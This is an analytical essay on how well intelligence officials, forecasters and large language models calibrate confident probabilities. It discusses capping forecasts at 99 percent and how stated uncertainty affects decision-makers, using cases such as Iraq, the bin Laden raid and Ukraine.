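*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a much larger group. The participants were 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were attending courses at four defence colleges. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, giving 63,130 estimates in total. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

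When these officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time. They answered 0 or 100 percent 6,835 times, according to Friedman, and were wrong in more than a quarter of those cases, which comes to at least 1,700 mistakes. All nineteen groups that took the survey were overconfident, and the pattern held across nearly every subset of questions, so a few trick questions are unlikely to explain it.

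The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50 percent to everything. Individually, 68 percent of them would have done better with that approach. They did have some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit.

The evidence from a forecasting tournament is milder. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a competition in which rival research teams forecast world events. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) examined three years of forecasts from the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Its 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election in January 2012. They gave the outcome they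 thought likeliest an average probability of 65.4 percent, and it happened 63.3 percent of the time. Their calibration was excellent overall but got worse at the top of the scale.

| Source | Stated probability | How often the judgment was right |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman | 90% | 57% |
| Friedman | 95% | 62% |
| Friedman | "Almost certain" | 68% |
| Friedman | 0 or 100% | Less than 75% |
| Moore and colleagues | 95% | 90% |
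| Moore and colleagues | 100% | 84% |

In the tournament, forecasts made with complete certainty came true less often than forecasts of 95 percent. These certain forecasts made up 7.8 percent of the total, or about 38,600. They were far from independent, because there were only 344 questions and one surprising event could make hundreds of forecasters wrong at once.

Forecasts above 95 percent in the tournament were generally no more accurate than those from 86 to 95 percent. The worst of the extreme forecasts came soon after a question opened. Moore and colleagues compare the forecasters who made them to batters who accept a greater risk of striking out for the chance of a home run. The tournament used the Brier score, which does little to discourage such bets.

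A cap of 99 percent would have made little difference to either group. If exactly a quarter of the officials' certain answers were wrong, their average Brier score on those answers would be 0.250. Lowering those answers to 99 percent certainty would improve the score only to 0.245, while lowering them to 75 percent would improve it to 0.188. Only the log score would improve greatly under the cap. These people needed to lower their confidence by far more than one percentage point.

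Friedman also found that the officials were more prone to believe false statements than to reject true ones. The statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time, but those they gave a "remote chance" were true only 12 percent of the time. To check that his wording had not caused this, Friedman randomly gave some participants the reverse of a statement. Half might estimate the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chances that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100 percent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110.

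Setting a cap and floor equally far from 100 and 0 percent, such as at 99 and 1 percent, implies that wrongly calling something true is as common as wrongly calling it false. These officials' claims that something was true deserved more doubt than their claims that something was false. Friedman suggests estimating the chances of several competing explanations together. In 2002, for example, American analysts could have weighed the chance that Iraq wanted its aluminium tubes for enriching uranium alongside the chance that it wanted them for rockets, which turned out to be the correct explanation.

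### American reports and the prediction market

Stastny and Lehner tested finished intelligence, which the survey and the tournament did not, by comparing 99 forecasts from American reports with the prices on an internal prediction market. The average gap between the probability and the outcome was 42 points for the reports and 30 for the market. The reports were also less well calibrated than the Canadian unit's forecasts, with a calibration error of 0.097 compared with 0.016.

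Three of the five events that the reports rated between 80 and 100 percent happened, as did four of the 19 rated between 0 and 20 percent. With so few cases, chance could easily explain both results. The market did better. All six events in its top group happened, and only one of the 33 in its bottom group did.

The clearest failures were in the middle of the scale. Of the 22 events that the reports seemed to rate at around 50 percent, only two happened, and of the 24 at around 70 percent, only eight did. The analysts apparently expected far more events than occurred, which resembles the false positives in Friedman's survey. A cap at the top of the scale would not affect such mistakes.

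However, these probabilities may not reflect the reports' own judgments, because five experienced analysts inferred them from the reports' wording. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, objects that each analyst had given a personal forecast on the same question a few minutes earlier and could hardly have forgotten it. The analysts' personal forecasts correlated at 0.52 with the probabilities they inferred from the reports, and the better forecasters also inferred more accurate probabilities from them. Mandel concludes that the study really compared the market with five individual analysts.

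Stastny and Lehner had anticipated the problem. They checked whether readers whose own forecasts were higher than the average inferred probability also inferred higher probabilities. Readers' forecasts and inferences were on the same side of that average 61 percent of the time, which Stastny and Lehner considered a small effect. The correlation that Mandel reports isn't conclusive either, because a knowledgeable reader and a knowledgeable author will often agree about an event, even if the reader interprets the report perfectly.

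Mandel's other evidence is more damaging. The readers' own initial forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.194, almost the same as the market's 0.188, but the probabilities they inferred from the reports scored a worse 0.252. Either the specialists who wrote the reports were worse forecasters than five of their colleagues working alone, or accuracy was lost in turning words into numbers. The second seems at least as likely, because the readers often disagreed about what a report meant. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well American analysts forecast, and it can't usefully test a 99 percent limit with only five forecasts in the top group.

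Some other evidence suggests that working for an intelligence service is not enough to make people cautious. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's analysis of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates, which found that the judgments were quite overconfident at first but became more accurate over time.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how hard the questions were. The Canadian analysts' forecasts were on the correct side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases, and as Mandel remarks in Policy Options, it is hard to be overconfident when you are usually correct. IARPA deliberately chose hard questions for its tournament and tried to leave out events with less than a 10 percent or more than a 90 percent chance of happening, so forecasters could justifiably be certain about few of them at the start. An intelligence report, by contrast,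 can include many judgments that are nearly certain for good reason.

But easy questions cannot fully explain the Canadian record. In the first study, the typical analyst's forecast was underconfident by 10.6 points on the harder questions and 4.4 on the easier ones, whereas people usually become more overconfident as questions get harder. In the second study, the reports' key judgments, which presumably covered the most significant questions, were as accurate as the rest. Still, the "harder" questions were only harder than the unit's others, and some may have been easier than a typical tournament question.

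The survey participants had to put a probability on every statement, but an analyst who is unsure can write that something "might" happen. About 16 percent of the Canadian unit's forecasts had no number for this reason, and in the later study 1,609 of the 3,622 forecasts could not be scored. When Mandel and Barnes treated the first study's forecasts without numbers as 50 percent, the average Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.097. That is still a good score, but using 50 percent assumes that those forecasts expressed no real opinion. If readers took "might" as a warning that an attack was likely, the analysts' record would look worse.

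Review by managers is another possible cause. A Canadian forecast began with one analyst, but a manager reviewed it and could discuss it with the analyst, and other experts and officials often contributed. The final number therefore reflected the organisation's judgement as much as the analyst's. Friedman's participants answered alone and put in much less effort than they would on a real decision, so he presents his results as a measure of their intuition. He is unsure whether working in groups would reduce the bias, since like-minded people can also push one another towards more extreme views.

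The tournament offers a partial test, because the organisers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15. Among volunteers without training, those working alone were overconfident by 4.3 points and those in teams by 2.8. The teams were less overconfident mainly because they were right more often. Discussion may help, but the effect was much too small to explain the difference between the Canadian analysts and Friedman's officials. A manager with the power to reject a forecast might have more influence than an online teammate, but nobody has tested this on real intelligence reports.

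Mandel and Barnes put more weight on accountability. Their analysts had to defend each judgment to managers and sceptical readers, while a survey participant or an anonymous expert in a research project loses little by being wrong. As evidence, they note that analysts were more underconfident on questions that mattered more to policymakers. The median forecast was too cautious by 7.1 points on these questions and by 4.4 on the less important ones. Important questions also tended to be harder, but importance still had an effect after Mandel and Barnes allowed for difficulty.

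This fits the idea that analysts hedge when a mistake would have serious consequences, but the effect is modest. Difficulty and importance together accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in underconfidence. The comparison also can't separate an analyst's wish to avoid blame from a sincere belief that important questions deserve extra care. If accountability does make analysts more cautious, a cap adds to that caution on the questions where decision-makers most need a clear answer.

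The results of a later experiment only partly fit this explanation. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts on the populations of large cities. They expected the analysts to be overconfident because nobody would hold them responsible for their answers. On one task, the analysts gave a range that they were 90 percent sure contained a city's population, and they were overconfident, as their ranges were too narrow. But they were underconfident on the other task, where they judged whether statements comparing two cities were true or false and gave their confidence in each answer.

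The same people can be overconfident or underconfident depending on the task, and analysts can be too cautious even when nothing is at stake. Friedman's officials also answered factual questions alone and without consequences, yet they were extremely overconfident. Accountability and review by managers therefore cannot explain why these two surveys came out differently. The explanation must be the questions, the way participants gave their answers, or the difference between intelligence analysts and other officials, but the two studies do not show which.

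Training has a more consistent effect. It makes people less confident. In the tournament, an hour of training on probability and bias reduced the overconfidence of volunteers who worked alone from 4.3 points to 2.0, and the benefit lasted through the forecasting year. Trained volunteers in teams were overconfident by only 0.7 points. Friedman randomly chose some participants to read a short explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. They spent an average of two minutes on it and scored 0.274, better than the 0.291 of those who had not seen it. That is a worthwhile gain for two minutes of reading, but the trained officials would still have done better by answering 50 percent to every question.

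After a commercial course lasting three to four hours, Kelly and Mandel's analysts gave wider ranges, which corrected much of their overconfidence on that task. But they also became less confident about the true-or-false statements, where they had already been too cautious. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered the analysts' confidence in general without making them better at recognising when they were right. A cap can likewise only lower confidence, so it would slightly improve the judgments of Friedman's officials and slightly worsen those of a unit like the Canadian one.

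## How often are AI systems right when they are nearly certain?

Published results are mixed. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, found that OpenAI's o3 model was almost always right when it gave an event less than a 10 percent or more than a 90 percent chance. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, put 300 questions to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and 13 of its 56 most confident forecasts were wrong. Both studies took their questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. Much of the difference probably comes from what information the models had and how the researchers obtained probabilities from them.

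### Asking for a number

A large language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word and then picking one. A developer can therefore read the probability of the word "yes" directly, or can ask the model to write a figure such as "85 percent" in its answer. The model generates the written figure like any other text, so it may not match the calculated probability.

The training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant seems to make both kinds of number less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used multiple-choice knowledge questions to compare six openly available models before and after this training. On average, the training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of the calculated probabilities by 13.1 points.

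They also showed the models a possible answer, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. The models' confidence in the same answer averaged 16 to 27 points higher when it was presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. A synthesis tool that drafts an assessment and then rates it in the same conversation could easily rate its draft too highly for the same reason. Presenting the draft as someone else's work is a simple remedy, though nobody has shown that it works as well for forecasts as for quiz questions.

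Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88 percent, but they were right 79 percent of the time. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age already reached, and estimated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. The correct probabilities came from American life tables. The models adjusted their confidence too little for difficulty, as people usually do. For guesses within one year, they gave a 34 percent chance when the true figure was about 10 percent, and for guesses within 20 years, they gave 81 percent when it was 92 percent.

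The models also tended to give round numbers. In the life-expectancy test, 91 percent of the figures from models without extended reasoning were multiples of five, compared with 61 percent for reasoning models. A model that uses only multiples of five cannot give a figure between 95 and 100 percent, much as the Canadian scale had no value between 9/10 and 10/10. If a developer put a 99 percent cap in the prompt, the model would have one more figure available, but the cap would not make it better at judging when to use that figure.

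### Averaging repeated runs

Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get 70 percent on one run and 85 on the next. Averaging several runs removes some of this noise. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a web search tool and 1,587 questions about events after its training data ended. Averaging ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1417.

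Averaging also makes extreme forecasts rarer, as it did with readers' estimates of what American reports meant. The average can reach 100 percent only if every run does. Capping each run at 99 percent would have little effect here, lowering the average by at most one point.

Yuan and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 about the opposite of each event. The two probabilities should add up to 100 percent, but the total was typically off by about 22 points (the square root of the average squared gap). Friedman's officials made a similar error when they gave opposite statements a combined 110 percent. Averaging ten runs cut the model's gap to about 11 points. An agency can run this check before the outcome is known. If a tool gives 97 percent to "no attack this month" and 25 percent to "an attack this month", the 97 percent is unreliable.

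However, when the researchers told GPT-5.1 to revise its forecasts so that related ones were consistent, the forecasts became perfectly consistent but the Brier score worsened to 0.1577. The researchers had more success training a smaller model to read the reasoning behind each set of related forecasts before adjusting them. This improved the Brier score to 0.1375 and cut the typical gap to about 7 points.

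### Combining evidence by formula

When a model reads all the evidence at once and gives a probability, nobody can tell how much each report contributed. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) moves the final calculation outside the model. The method starts with a probability that doesn't take the new evidence into account, based on past data if there are any. The model then reads one item at a time, without seeing the others or the running total, and judges how strongly it supports or opposes each possible answer. A fixed table converts each judgment into a likelihood ratio, and ordinary code combines the ratios using Bayes' rule.

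On questions where several answers may be true, an item of evidence that strongly supports one answer multiplies that answer's odds by about 5.7. If the answer starts at 50 percent, one such item raises its probability to 85 percent, two raise it to 97 percent and three to 99.5 percent. The last step is plain arithmetic, so an analyst can remove one report, rerun the calculation and see how much the result changes.

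LEAP caps the effect of each piece of evidence instead of the final answer. For example, a report that directly gives a result can multiply the odds by at most about 20 before the code weights it by type. At normal weight, such a report can raise an even chance to about 95 percent at most. This seems a better place for a cap in an intelligence tool, because one forged report can't produce near certainty, but several independent reports still can.

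The reports do have to be independent. LEAP has the model name the source behind each item and keeps only one item per source. When Chen and colleagues turned this step off, the ECE rose from 8.8 points to 15.8, because the code counted repeated reports more than once. The step would catch forty articles that quote the same press release, but it would probably miss forty reports that one fabricator planted under different names.

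Another safeguard could backfire in intelligence work. When LEAP forecasts a quantity from past data, it discards any item that implies a value more than four standard deviations from the starting estimate. In a forecast of Apple's share price, this sensibly removed an analyst's long-term target of $190 when the shares were trading around $250. But if a tool estimated the number of troops near a border, the same rule could discard the first accurate report of a sudden build-up. The estimate would not change however many such reports arrived, just as a probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence.

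Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with the same models reading the same evidence all at once. Their 347 tasks consisted of 157 forecasts and 190 questions with answers that could be looked up. On a subset of 60 tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, LEAP cut the ECE from 18.4 points to 8.8. In one case, the all-at-once method assigned an 85 percent probability to the wrong cathedral, while LEAP assigned 54 percent to the right one. In another, LEAP had no usable evidence and assigned 25 percent to each of four dates, while the all-at-once method assigned 63 percent to a wrong date. These results are encouraging, but 60 tasks are far too few to test claims of 99 percent.

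### Recalibrating, and where to put the cap

A developer can also adjust a tool's probabilities after the tool produces them. Yuan and colleagues tried a fixed rule from an earlier forecasting system. The rule is based on the observation that language models tend to hedge towards 50 percent. It raises the odds to a power, as Mandel and Barnes did for the Canadian analysts, but the exponent is 1.73 (the square root of 3) instead of their 2.2.

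| Model's forecast | After the adjustment |
|---|---|
| 60% | 67% |
| 90% | 97.8% |
| 95% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 99.97% |
| 100% | 100% |

The adjustment slightly worsened GPT-5.1's Brier score, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The difference is small, and Yuan and colleagues did not test whether chance could explain it. The 1.73 came from a different system, whereas Mandel and Barnes had fitted their 2.2 to the Canadian unit's own forecasts. GPT-5.1 may also not have been hedging in its original forecasts.

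If a tool also has a cap, the developer has to apply it after this adjustment. Otherwise, the adjustment will raise a forecast capped at 99 percent to 99.97 percent.

Capping forecasts too early also does harm when the tool is overconfident and needs the opposite adjustment. Suppose its record shows that the developer should take the square root of the odds. A forecast of 99 percent then becomes 91 percent, and one of 99.9 percent becomes 97 percent. If the tool had already capped both forecasts at 99 percent, both would become 91 percent, and the decision-maker would lose a real difference between them. A forecast of exactly 100 percent is worse because its odds are infinite, and raising them to any positive power leaves them infinite. The tool should therefore keep its original forecasts, limit them to just short of 0 and 100 percent, and apply any 99 percent cap only to the final figures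 it reports.

### Two tests on the same exchange

Yang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025. Every model got the same news reports, collected by a search tool, and Kalshi's current prices. The researchers left out forecasts made within three hours of the outcome. Among the models they highlight, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and an ECE of 4.2 points, compared with 0.187 and 6.9 points for the market prices. The best-calibrated of the 23 models was o3, and it was better calibrated than the worst mainly on forecasts near 0 and 100 percent.

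This is good evidence that a language model can make reliable confident forecasts, but the conditions were favorable. The models had access to the betting prices, so some near-certain forecasts may have repeated a near-certain price. About three quarters of the events were in sports. The 1,367 events contained 72,136 yes-or-no questions, or about 53 each. When an event has a separate question for every team that might win a championship, nearly all the answers are no, and most of them are easy to predict. The group of most confident forecasts ran from 90 to 100 percent, which is too wide a range to test claims of 99 percent.

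Nel gave five models 300 questions and the rules for settling each one, but no news or prices. All the questions closed in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. The prompt told the models to be calibrated, but all five were overconfident.

| Model | Right overall | Wrong when more than 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 21% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67% | 31% |
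| Qwen3-235B | 66% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 15% |

Some of Nel's other figures look much worse, but they should probably be ignored. Events that GPT-5.2 rated at 90 percent or more happened only 34 percent of the time. The prompt asked for the probability of a "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50 percent only once in 300 questions, even though 60 percent of the answers were "no". It was presumably stating its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, so a confident "no" was recorded as a confident "yes". If so, Nel's finding that extended reasoning harmed GPT-5.2's calibration is unreliable, because the same mix-up would have inflated its calibration error. A synthesis tool could make this mistake too, which would be far more dangerous than ordinary overconfidence, because a 95 percent chance of no attack would reach the decision-maker as a 95 percent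 chance of an attack.

Claude used the whole scale, so its results are easier to trust. It gave 20 events a chance of about 90 percent or more, and six did not happen. It gave 36 events a chance of about 10 percent or less, and seven happened. Its probabilities implied about three mistakes in these 56 forecasts, but it made 13. A cap of 99 percent would not have fixed this, because Claude's confidence in these forecasts averaged about 95 percent and it was right only about 77 percent of the time.

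The two studies are compatible if a model's confident forecasts are much more reliable when it has good evidence. Yang and colleagues found some support for this, since the models in their test that got neither news nor prices made the worst forecasts. An intelligence tool would have plenty to read, so its situation would be closer to their test than to Nel's. But some of its sources may be trying to deceive it, and neither study covers that. AI companies have also released stronger models since, so the error rates may be out of date.

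### Training models on different scoring rules

Developers can use scoring rules to train a model as well as to grade it. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, on 7,076 questions about past news events. Each copy made eight forecasts per question using only news from before a cutoff date. Training then made the copy more likely to produce the forecasts that had scored better than the average of the eight. The copies differed only in their scoring rule, and all five rules were strictly proper, so each rewarded honest probabilities.

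The researchers then tested the copies on 965 new questions. Two of the rules come from a family that lets the designer choose which probabilities matter most.

| Rule used in training | Brier score | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 | 11.0 |
| Log score | 0.165 | 4.3 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 5.7 |
| Spherical score | 0.168 | 5.4 |
| Extra weight on low probabilities | 0.168 | 4.5 |
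| Extra weight near 50% | 0.173 | 9.5 |

Every rule helped, although the one that concentrated on forecasts near 50 percent barely improved calibration. The log score, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily, gave the best result. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training three times each, the average ECE was 4.3 points for the log score and 6.6 for the Brier. One of the three log runs did no better than the typical Brier run, so the log score's advantage is likely but not certain.

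Training on the log score does not seem to have kept the model away from the ends of the scale, though one might expect it to. The trained copies, including the one trained on the log score, gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained model did. This was reasonable, because only 28.5 percent of the events in the test happened. The study does not give separate failure rates for forecasts below 1 percent or above 99 percent, so it can't show whether the log score made the most extreme forecasts more reliable.

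The training also capped forecasts. Before scoring them, the software moved anything below 0.1 percent or above 99.9 percent to those limits, which kept the worst log penalty at about 6.9. This prevented infinite penalties, but a wrong forecast of 100 percent received the same penalty as a wrong forecast of 99.9 percent, so the training did nothing to discourage claims of complete certainty. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that the limit punishes overconfidence at the low end less than the full log score would. To keep a model from giving 0 or 100 percent, a developer would have to add a separate penalty for those figures or change them afterwards.

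### The warning about Ukraine

Companies that sell intelligence tools sometimes point to a single successful forecast. Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, reports that Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor working for a US government client, used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80 percent certainty. The company's system draws on more than 5,000 streams of public data, including news and satellite images.

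If the company made the forecast as described, it was a good one. Russia invaded in February 2022, so the warning would date from around October 2021. But a single success is little evidence that the system's next 80 percent forecast can be trusted. Suppose a client thinks there is an even chance that the system has skill, and that a system without skill would have forecast 50 percent. The invasion was 1.6 times as likely under the 80 percent forecast as under the 50 percent one. By Bayes' rule, the client's belief that the system has skill should rise only from 50 percent to about 62 percent.

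Even that is too generous if the client heard about the forecast because it came true. Suppose twenty companies had each tossed a coin to decide whether to give the invasion an 80 percent or a 20 percent chance. About ten would have given it 80 percent and could later cite that as a success, while the rest would have kept quiet.

Bajak does not report how many other events the system rated at around 80 percent, how many of those happened, or whether the Ukraine forecast had a deadline. If the system had also predicted a dozen invasions that never happened, its warning about Ukraine would look more like luck. Because 80 percent is well short of near certainty, even a full record of the system's forecasts at that level would not show whether its 99 percent forecasts are reliable.

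Information is also missing about another of the company's successes. In a 2019 operation against Chinese fentanyl trafficking, its system found twice as many companies engaged in illegal or suspicious trade as human analysts had, and 400 percent more people. A longer list is useful only if most of the names belong on it, and Bajak does not say how many were included by mistake.

Rhombus Power also says it alerts government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches and Chinese space operations. These events would be a much better test than Ukraine, because they happen often and outsiders can usually confirm them. If the company or its customers published every alert with its date, probability and deadline, along with the launches the system missed, anyone could check whether its confident warnings were right as often as the stated probabilities implied.

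## Does a stated doubt keep the decision-maker responsible?

One argument for stating doubt rests on the division of labour between analysts, who judge how likely an event is, and decision-makers, who choose the response. Choosing a response means weighing the harms and benefits of acting, and the decision-maker may later have to answer for that judgment. If analysts report certainty, the response can seem to follow from the facts alone, and people can easily overlook the decision-maker's judgment.

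Decision-makers may delegate their senses and sense-making, as Martin puts it, but not the choice of how much uncertainty to accept.

Officials often leave out the probability. In 2009, General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan and told President Obama that this offered "the best prospect for success". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, point out that the best available chance may still not be worth taking. Obama had to judge whether the soldiers would improve the odds enough to justify the expected costs, which McChrystal's report did not explicitly address.

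### When is a probability high enough?

In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson explain a simple rule for this kind of choice, which comes from weather forecasting. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L. If the chance of the loss is p, doing nothing costs pL on average. Taking the precaution is cheaper when pL is greater than C:

act when p > C / L

The rule explains why officials can read the same assessment and rightly do different things. Suppose analysts see a 30 percent chance of an attack on a port this month. One official could spend £3 million to move the ammunition stored there and save £60 million of it from destruction. Another could close the port, which would cost £40 million in lost trade and prevent £80 million of damage. A third could strike the enemy first, which would also prevent £80 million of damage but lead to £120 million of losses in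 the resulting fighting.

| Option | Cost | Loss prevented | Act above | At 30% | At 99% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the ammunition | £3m | £60m | 5% | Act | Act | Act |
| Close the port | £40m | £80m | 50% | Wait | Act | Act |
| Strike first | £120m | £80m | Never | Wait | Wait | Wait |

At 30 percent, leaving the ammunition in place would cost £18 million on average, so the first official should spend the £3 million. Leaving the port open would cost £24 million on average and closing it would cost £40 million, so the second official should leave it open. Both officials have read the assessment correctly, and the analysts could not have told both of them what to do without knowing the cost of each option.

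Real decisions involve lives and alliances as well as money, so the thresholds are rough and people will disagree about them. That makes it more important to know who set the threshold.

The last column of the table raises a problem for the argument. Striking first is a bad idea even if the attack is certain, so at 100 percent the official still has to weigh the consequences and choose. Reporting 100 percent instead of 99 rarely changes the rule's answer, because the threshold would have to lie between the two, as it does when a precaution costs £79.5 million and prevents a loss of £80 million.

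It matters more when acting on a false report would do great harm. The examples above assume that a precaution costs the same whether or not the attack comes. If it doesn't, let B be the net benefit of acting when the report is true and H the harm of acting when it is false. The rule becomes:

act when p / (1 − p) > H / B

Suppose an early-warning system reports incoming missiles, and a mistaken retaliation would do 1,000 times as much harm as a prompt and justified one would do good. The leader should then retaliate only if the odds that the report is true are better than 1,000 to 1, which means a probability above 99.9 percent. At 99 percent the odds are only 99 to 1, so the leader should clearly wait. At 100 percent, the harm of a false alarm drops out of the calculation, because the leader has been given no chance of one to weigh.

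Rounding a high probability up to certainty can therefore take a choice away from the decision-maker, mainly when a mistake would be catastrophic. In most other cases, it only makes the choice easier to overlook.

### The "slam dunk"

In December 2002, CIA director George Tenet told President George W. Bush that the case on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction was a "slam dunk", according to journalist Bob Woodward's *Plan of Attack* (2004). The United States invaded Iraq three months later and found no stockpiles. Tenet wrote in a 2007 memoir that he had been talking about how much the government could improve its public presentation, and that the remark did not lead Bush to war.

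Even if Woodward's version is right, certainty about the weapons did not settle what to do about them. French president Jacques Chirac told *Time* in February 2003 that Iraq probably had weapons of mass destruction other than nuclear ones, but he opposed the invasion. Chirac and Bush disagreed much less about whether the weapons existed than about whether a war would do more good than harm.

Friedman and colleagues nevertheless think the apparent certainty mattered. American officials implied that their intelligence was reliable, but their judgments depended on circumstantial evidence and questionable informants. If officials had made this clearer, members of Congress and the administration might still have thought Iraq was probably pursuing these weapons, but they might have found it harder to justify regime change. This is plausible, though it can't be tested. A leader who has to defend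 a war on an 80 percent chance must explain why 80 percent is enough, and opponents can then dispute that explanation.

Stated doubt would not have restrained everyone. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reports that Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the government to treat even a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon as a certainty when deciding how to respond. Such a low cost-loss threshold could be defensible for a minor precaution against a nuclear attack, but it is much harder to defend for an invasion. Under this policy, lowering an estimate from 100 percent to 60 does not change the decision. It does make the policy's role in the decision clear, because nobody can then claim that the intelligence left no alternative.

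### A range of estimates for one compound

In the spring of 2011, American officials disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The journalist Mark Bowden reports in *The Finish* (2012) that their estimates ranged from 95 percent down to 40 or even 30. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, put the odds at about 60 percent. He had also worked on Iraq, and he told Obama that the circumstantial case for Iraqi weapons had been stronger than the case for bin Laden's presence. Obama concluded that the odds were about even and approved the raid.

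Under the rule with B and H, the probability determines how large B, the value of finding bin Laden, must be relative to H, the harm of a raid on strangers in a country that had not agreed to it. At 95 percent, the raid is worthwhile if B is more than a nineteenth of H. At 40 percent, B must be at least one and a half times H. If Obama meant the coin toss literally, approving the raid meant judging that success would do more good than a mistaken raid would do harm, and no analyst could have made that judgment for him.

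The estimates varied widely, and Obama told Bowden that the percentages had disguised the uncertainty instead of giving him more useful information. He may have discarded some information by treating the dispute as a coin toss. If four officials say 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent, their average is about 69 percent, and at that figure B has to be only 45 percent of H. But a simple average would be wrong too if the officials had all relied on the same evidence and some had read it badly.

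The bin Laden raid is the best support for the claim that stated doubt keeps the decision-maker responsible. Obama knew that the compound might hold someone else, so he could not have said afterward that the CIA had assured him bin Laden was there. He would have been responsible whether the raid succeeded or failed. But this is a single case, and Obama asked for the doubts, whereas a less curious president might have heard only the 95 percent estimate.

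### The warnings about Ukraine

For months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and Britain warned their allies, many of whom did not believe them. Taipei Times published an account based on interviews with more than 100 insiders. In November 2021, President Biden sent the CIA's director, William Burns, to Moscow. When Burns returned, Biden asked whether he thought Putin was going to invade, and Burns answered "Yes." Biden often asked yes-or-no questions, according to Burns. A yes-or-no answer does not include a probability such as 70 or 95 percent.

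Biden's response was still closer to the cost-loss rule than to blind trust. He decided it was time to start planning, whether or not the intelligence was right. Unneeded planning does little harm compared with a war that takes a government by surprise, so planning would have been worthwhile even if the probability of war was fairly low.

The allies had several reasons to doubt the American and British warnings. One European foreign minister told the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, that they remembered 2003 and had believed the Americans then. John Foreman, the British defence attaché in Moscow, called the reluctance to trust the warnings "definitely a legacy of Iraq". The Americans and British also hid where their most sensitive intelligence came from, so the allies had to take their word for it. The French ambassador to Ukraine said that France had the same information about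 the troops but differed over what Putin was thinking. Several European services thought that an invasion would fail and that Putin was too rational to try it.

Some discounting was reasonable. Suppose an ally thought there was a 60 percent chance that an American warning of 95 percent rested on sound evidence, and would otherwise have put the chance of invasion at 10 percent. The ally's own figure should have been:

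0.95 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.61

That is well below 95 percent but far more than enough to justify modest precautions. Many European countries acted on this logic, and by mid-February they had cut their staff in Kyiv to a minimum and drawn up evacuation plans. In January, a few officers in Ukraine's military intelligence agency had rented safe houses and withdrawn large amounts of cash under cover of a training exercise.

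How the Americans and British expressed their doubt does not seem to have mattered much. In mid-November, the US director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, told NATO's intelligence chiefs that there was a real chance of a massive invasion. Britain's defence secretary told President Zelensky that it was a matter of "when" and not "if". Later, CIA contacts told a Ukrainian intelligence official in Washington at every meeting that it was happening for sure. Zelensky and the French and German governments remained unconvinced.

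Zelensky also held back because he feared that talk of war would cause a panic and wreck the economy. Two days before the invasion, Ukraine's security council rejected martial law, which would have let the army move its troops, and chose a weaker state of emergency. The invasion removed any doubt about the facts, but Ukrainian officers still disagree about the decision because they weigh the harms differently, as the objection about 100 percent would lead us to expect. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, who commanded the army, thinks the government should have imposed martial law in January, or February at the latest. A general in military intelligence thinks that if Zelensky had told everyone to prepare for war, millions would have fled and the country would probably have fallen.

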